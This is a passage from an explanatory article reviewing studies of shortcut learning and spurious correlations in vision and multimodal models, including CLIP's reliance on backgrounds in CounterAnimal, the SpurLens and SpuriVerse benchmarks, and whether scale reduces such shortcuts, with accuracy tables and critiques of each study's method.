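For the X-rays, the researchers trained a COVID-19 classifier on PubMedCLIP's internal values, using negative images mostly from the NIH and positive images from a collection on GitHub. Its accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6% on the whole test set and 75.2% on the GitHub images alone. The false alarm rate rose from 14% to 40%, though the latter figure represents only ten false alarms among 25 negative GitHub images. PubMedCLIP may not be the only cause, because about 94% of the negative training images came from the NIH and none of the positive ones did. Recognizing the source would therefore have helped any classifier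 separate the two classes in training, a problem DeGrave and colleagues had already found.

The study also covers anomaly detectors, which learn from pictures of faultless products and flag anything unusual. They also learn without labels, though they are not web-scale models. One detector, D2Neighbors, scores a picture by its distance from the most similar faultless pictures. When the researchers switched to a better resizing program, which smooths pictures as it shrinks them, the share of defects D2Neighbors missed rose from 4% to 26%. The detector had relied partly on fine pixel noise, which the smoothing removed. PatchCore, a more sophisticated detector, also got worse. Slightly blurring all pictures before they reached the detectors almost eliminated the problem.

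### Is the data or the learning method to blame?

Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that these shortcuts come less from the data than from the learning method. The training tasks don't require a model to learn much about the fish. SimCLR and Barlow Twins are trained to match two crops of the same picture, and a person in the middle is often enough for that. CLIP is trained to match pictures with their captions, and printed text or a face often helps.

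The explanation fits the cues they found, but the comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of the training method from that of the data. CLIP learned from captioned internet pictures, while the network trained with labels learned from ImageNet, so either the method or the data could explain why CLIP responds more to text. The training method also can't create a shortcut alone, since the logo helps a truck classifier only because it appears more often on one kind of truck.

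### Polar bears on grass

CLIP became known for its robustness because it did well on altered versions of ImageNet on which ordinary classifiers do poorly. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) object that these tests were designed around the weaknesses of ImageNet models. They built a test called CounterAnimal around CLIP's weaknesses.

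They downloaded 300 to 800 photographs of each animal from iNaturalist, a website for wildlife sightings, removed unclear ones and labelled the backgrounds by hand. They then ran a small CLIP model on the photographs and kept the animals for which its accuracy differed by more than five percentage points between backgrounds. For each of these 45 animals, they put the photographs with the highest-accuracy background in the easy group and those with the lowest-accuracy background in the hard group. The small model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but only 70.9% of those on grass.

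The easy backgrounds are usually the common ones. Wang and colleagues searched LAION-5B, a huge public collection of captioned web pictures, and counted backgrounds among the 100 best matches for each animal. The easy background was more common for 36 of the 44 animals they list. Polar bears appeared on snow 17 times and on grass once.

The next table shows the accuracy, in percent, of CLIP models released between 2021 and 2023 and of older networks trained on ImageNet. The CLIP models range in size from small (ViT-B) to very large (ViT-bigG). LAION-400M and LAION-2B are datasets of about 400 million and two billion pictures. The last column shows results on a second version of the test, in which the groups were chosen using an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50.

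| Model and training pictures | Easy | Hard | Drop | Drop when ResNet-50 chose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, LAION-400M (chose the groups) | 67.1 | 37.0 | 30.2 | 19.7 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, LAION-400M | 73.1 | 52.2 | 20.9 | 20.5 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, LAION-2B | 73.2 | 53.2 | 20.0 | 16.5 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, LAION-400M | 80.9 | 63.3 | 17.6 | 17.1 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, LAION-2B | 82.2 | 66.3 | 16.0 | 15.8 |
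| CLIP ViT-L/14, DataComp-1B | 89.3 | 79.9 | 9.4 | 11.8 |
| CLIP ViT-bigG/14, LAION-2B | 87.6 | 77.0 | 10.6 | 12.4 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 81.4 | 66.1 | 15.4 | 27.7 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 85.0 | 75.0 | 10.0 | 18.4 |
| ConvNeXt-L, ImageNet | 89.1 | 81.5 | 7.7 | 12.7 |

Training on five times as many pictures reduced the drop by only 0.9 points for ViT-B/16 and 1.6 points for ViT-L/14. Using a larger model helped much more. Among models trained on LAION-2B, the drop was 20.0 points for ViT-B/16 but 10.6 for ViT-bigG/14. Better pictures also helped. ViT-L/14 lost only 9.4 points when trained on the strictly filtered DataComp-1B.

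### What does CounterAnimal measure?

In the first version of the test, ImageNet models lost less accuracy than CLIP models of similar size. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that CLIP has learned different spurious correlations. In the second version, which used a different model to select the photographs, the ImageNet models' drops grew by 5 to 12 points, while most CLIP models lost about as much as before. CounterAnimal is evidence that CLIP models do worse in some surroundings, but it doesn't show that they rely on backgrounds more than ImageNet models do, because that comparison depends heavily on which model is used to select the photographs.

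Two later papers question whether the background causes the drop. The easy and hard groups contain different photographs, and a polar bear on grass may also be further away or facing another direction. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes the errors mainly to viewpoint, size and confusion between similar animals. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) used a method called OCCAM to mask out the backgrounds. For some CLIP models, this hardly changed the gap between the groups, which stayed at about 10 points for a ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp and about 6 for a ViT-H/14 trained on another filtered collection.

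Both of these models had small drops in accuracy. If backgrounds explain little of the remaining drop, the strongest CLIP models rely on backgrounds even less than their CounterAnimal results suggest. For the weaker models, testing the same animal against different backgrounds would better isolate the effect of the background.

Wang and colleagues also ask whether captions should protect a model from shortcuts in the first place. In their simplified mathematical model there are two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and each picture has an object feature and a background feature. The object feature has mean y and variance σ². The background feature has mean μ · a, where a equals y with probability p in the training pictures. They prove that if p is close to 1 and

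μ ≥ (σ² + 2) / 2

then a CLIP model will be wrong about half the time or more when the background doesn't match the object. A caption such as "a polar bear" goes with the snow as well as with the bear, so matching pictures to captions gives the model no reason to prefer the bear.

One experiment trained CLIP further on nine kinds of object, each shown against its own background colour in 80% of its pictures. Training with captions made the model no more robust than training with ordinary labels, even when the captions named the colour.

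### Fire hydrants and streets

Multimodal language models can miss an object because something that usually appears with it is absent, or report an object that isn't there because something that usually appears with it is present. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) measures both kinds of mistake.

Take a fire hydrant and a road. The first measure compares how often a model correctly reports a hydrant with and without a road in the picture:

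PA gap = P(yes | hydrant, road) − P(yes | hydrant, no road)

The second compares how often it reports a hydrant in pictures that contain none:

HR gap = P(yes | no hydrant, road) − P(yes | no hydrant, no road)

Llama-3.2, a 2024 model from Meta, recognised 96% of fire hydrants in street scenes but only 83% of those in unusual places such as a warehouse. When there was no hydrant, it reported one seven times as often in street scenes as in random pictures.

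SpurLens finds spurious cues automatically. GPT-4 suggests up to 32 things that often appear with an object, and a detection program ranks the pictures by how clearly each thing is visible. The model being tested then answers three versions of a question such as "Is there a fire hydrant in the image?" for the pictures at the top and bottom of each ranking. SpurLens reports the cue with the largest gap in accuracy between the two groups.

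These are the average results in percent on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with 80 kinds of object:

| Model | Object found, companion present | Object found, companion absent | False report, companion present | False report, companion absent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2-VL 7B (2024) | 95.3 | 80.1 | 13.5 | 1.8 |
| Llama-3.2 11B (2024) | 95.0 | 80.0 | 18.1 | 3.8 |
| LLaVA-1.6 7B (2024) | 95.6 | 79.6 | 21.8 | 2.7 |
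| GPT-4o-mini (2024) | 88.0 | 67.6 | 11.2 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5 9B (2026) | 96.9 | 86.4 | 6.8 | 0.3 |

Qwen3.5 looks best here, but not on the 100 ImageNet classes in the same study. On those classes, its recognition rate fell from 97.0% with the companion to 83.3% without it, while the older Qwen2-VL's fell from 98.4% to 91.7%. Qwen3.5 also reported absent objects in 18.8% of pictures with the companion, compared with 12.1% for Qwen2-VL. Hosseini and colleagues warn against using the figures to rank models. They write that companions made false reports on ImageNet at least 18 times as common, which is true of the four 2024 models, but for Qwen3.5 false reports were only about ten times as common.

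Choosing the largest of many gaps exaggerates the average, although the researchers report that the gaps exceed those from a random baseline. The recognition figures with and without the cue also come from different photographs, so a hydrant without a road may be harder to see for some other reason. The false reports are stronger evidence, because they come from real pictures that show the cue without the object. On ImageNet, though, each picture has only one label, so some objects counted as absent may be present.

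One spurious cue was a bird feeder, which led LLaVA to report birds that weren't there. Neuhaus and colleagues had already found that ImageNet classifiers mistake feeders for hummingbirds, so the same cue can mislead models trained very differently.

Rewording the question helped little. When Qwen2-VL was asked to describe the picture first, its rate of false reports when a companion was present fell from 9.5% to 4.0%, but it also found fewer of the objects shown without their companions (82.3% instead of 91.9%). Telling the model which companion was most misleading didn't close the recognition gap either. The cause may be the image network, since simple classifiers trained on such a network's output had about as large a recognition gap as Qwen2-VL.

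### Questions with a misleading cue

SpurLens tests models only on whether an object is present. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) set out to cover more kinds of question, such as what the weather is like or what someone is doing. For example, an open umbrella may lead a model to answer "rainy" even though the sun is shining.

The researchers started with 55,911 multiple-choice questions from existing tests, of which GPT-4o (2024) got 11,225 wrong. GPT-4o itself attributed 1,717 of these errors to spurious correlations, and human reviewers agreed in 194 cases. For each of these, they generated ten pictures with the misleading cue and ten without it. They kept the 124 cases where the cue lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 percentage points or more.

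The table gives accuracy in percent for some of the 15 models they tested. Guessing would score 40.7% on the questions with a cue.

| Model | Original picture with the cue | Generated pictures with the cue | Ordinary questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 15.3 | 47.0 | 82.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B (2025) | 37.9 | 42.4 | 77.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | 27.4 | 37.4 | 78.8 |
| o4-mini (2025) | 33.1 | 51.5 | 82.0 |
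| o3 (2025) | 29.0 | 50.0 | 85.5 |

The first column overstates the problem. GPT-4o had already failed all of these questions, so its low score is largely a result of how they were chosen, and other models probably find many of the same questions hard. The generated pictures are a fairer test for o3 and o4-mini, which were not used to choose the cases. Both models still scored 30 to 35 points lower on them than on ordinary questions, but the ordinary questions come with different pictures, so the generated pictures without the cue would have been a better comparison.

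The benchmark also counts more kinds of error as spurious correlations than most research on image classifiers does. It includes confusion between similar things, such as mistaking a mannequin for a person, and overlooking someone in a corner because another figure stands out more. About a third of the cases involve objects that usually appear together, as when ski poles lead a model to misidentify a walker as a skier.

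Warning GPT-4o about misleading cues raised its accuracy on the original pictures from 16.1% to 41.9% and lowered its accuracy on ordinary questions only slightly. Further training had a larger effect. When Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL 7B on generated pictures with some of the cues, its accuracy on original pictures with other cues rose from 35.2% to 78.4%, but its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 81.2% to 67.2%.

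They conclude that the model learned to avoid shortcuts in general and that it normally needs them to do well. A simpler explanation is that the model may have learned to avoid the most obvious option, because every training question had a tempting wrong answer. That would also make it worse at ordinary questions. Adding ordinary questions to the training reduced both the gain and the loss.

### Does scale remove shortcuts or replace them?

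There is good evidence that scale helps. Larger CLIP models lose less accuracy in unfamiliar surroundings, and most networks pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21k confuse cues with objects less often. *From What to How* (2025) also found larger CLIP models more robust, in a test that included 50 of the cues from Spurious ImageNet. Some shortcuts that researchers have studied for years nearly disappear when a model doesn't train on the skewed dataset. Hosseini and colleagues report that Qwen2-VL answered correctly for 96.6% of the blond men in CelebA, while ordinary classifiers trained on CelebA get fewer than half right.

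SpuriVerse suggests that errors of this kind are now rare in ordinary tests, although its makers emphasise the low scores. The reviewers confirmed that a spurious correlation caused only 194 of GPT-4o's 11,225 errors, about one in 58. The true share may be higher, because GPT-4o did the first sorting and could have missed cases.

However, more data alone is a poor remedy for shortcuts. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) tested OpenAI's CLIP on Waterbirds, where it recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water but only 70.1% of those on land. CLIPpy, a related model trained on 12 million captioned pictures instead of 400 million, was less sensitive to the background. Qwen2-VL had a similar weakness in 2024, recognising 94.6% of waterbirds on water and 81.4% on land. Both tests used pictures of birds pasted onto backgrounds, and the pasting itself may also cause errors.

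Web-scale training also brings new weaknesses. According to *From What to How*, CLIP is less affected by spurious visual cues than linear classifiers are, but much more affected by printed text and by ambiguous names such as "crane", which can mean a bird or a machine.

Some cues that survive in larger models are common across the web, such as snow around polar bears and people holding fish, so adding more web pictures repeats these correlations. Correlations peculiar to a single collection should matter less, because pictures with one horse archive's tag would be a tiny fraction of two billion. But such correlations can return when developers adapt a large model to a small dataset, as in the COVID-19 experiment with PubMedCLIP, particularly because networks can easily classify pictures by collection.

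The newest model in these studies is a small version of Qwen3.5, which dates from February 2026. Its mixed results don't show how much the strongest models of late 2026 rely on such cues.
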